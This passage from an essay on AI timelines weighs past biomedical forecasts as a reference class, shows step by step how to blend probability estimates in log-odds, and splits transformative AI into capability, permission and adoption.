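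Hájek's argument shows that everyone has the reference class problem, but that is no reason to trust a particular class. The best protection is to choose the class by what caused the delays, before counting how its forecasts turned out. By that rule, because slow and risky tests in living bodies delayed the biomedical technologies, their record is a good guide to when an AI-designed drug will reach patients but a poor guide to when AI will match the best human AI researchers.

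### Blending two probabilities

Instead of multiplying a date, a forecaster can estimate the same event in two ways and combine the probabilities. Suppose that evidence about AI suggests a 60% chance by some year, and the biomedical class suggests 15%, close to the 17% for the forecasts that weren't about reading DNA. Both inputs are illustrative. One way to combine them is to average their log-odds:

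1. Turn each probability into odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. That gives 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5 and 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.176.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each, which gives 0.405 and −1.735.
3. Average them using the chosen weights. Equal weights give (0.405 − 1.735) ÷ 2 = −0.665.
4. Reverse the logarithm to get odds of 0.514, and divide by one plus the odds. The result is 0.514 ÷ 1.514, or 34%.

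If the biomedical class gets a weight of only one fifth, step 3 becomes 0.8 × 0.405 + 0.2 × (−1.735) = −0.023. The odds are then 0.978 and the blended probability is 49%.

| Weight on the biomedical class | Blended probability |
|---|---|
| none | 60% |
| one fifth | 49% |
| one third | 42% |
| one half | 34% |
| all | 15% |

An ordinary average with equal weights would give 37.5%, so the choice of method matters little here. It matters a lot when one of the estimates is close to zero. Blending 60% equally with the 0.4% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps gives 7% in log-odds and 30% as an ordinary average. Averaging in log-odds gives extreme figures more influence, so a forecaster should use it only if somebody has good grounds for being that confident.

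The weight given to this record should depend on how far the causes of delay in biomedicine apply to AI, how reliable the reference class is, and whether the initial forecast already allows for such delays. Past forecasts can show whether adjusting towards slower progress helps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, it would have made the experts' forecasts about AI tests worse and their forecasts about green hydrogen and carbon removal better.

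This record therefore justifies a weight of at most about one fifth for a milestone that AI can reach inside a computer, and a smaller weight would be reasonable. A weight of one half is defensible if the milestone requires clinical trials, new factories or robots. The forecaster should choose the weight before seeing the blended figure.

### From capability to effect

AI must be capable, permitted and widely used to be transformative. The probability of transformation by a given year is therefore the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists in time, that people are allowed to use it if it exists, and that they use it widely enough if allowed.

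A forecast of transformative AI by 2035 has to allow time for adoption, because a system that first works in December 2035 cannot have transformed the economy by the end of that year. If widespread use would take three years, the forecast depends on the probability that the capability exists by 2032.

If the 60% refers to that earlier date, and there is a 90% chance of permission and a 60% chance of wide enough use, the chance of transformation is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 32%. These figures are also illustrative, and the forecaster should revise the chance of wide use as evidence on productivity comes in.

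The biomedical class should be blended in only after multiplying the 60% for capability by the other two factors, which gives 32%. Most of the class's forecasts were about licences, approvals or treatments on sale, so its 15% already includes delays in permission and use. Blending before multiplying counts those delays twice. With equal weights, blending first gives 18% and multiplying first gives 23%. With a weight of one fifth on the biomedical class, the figures are 27% and 28%, so the order hardly matters.
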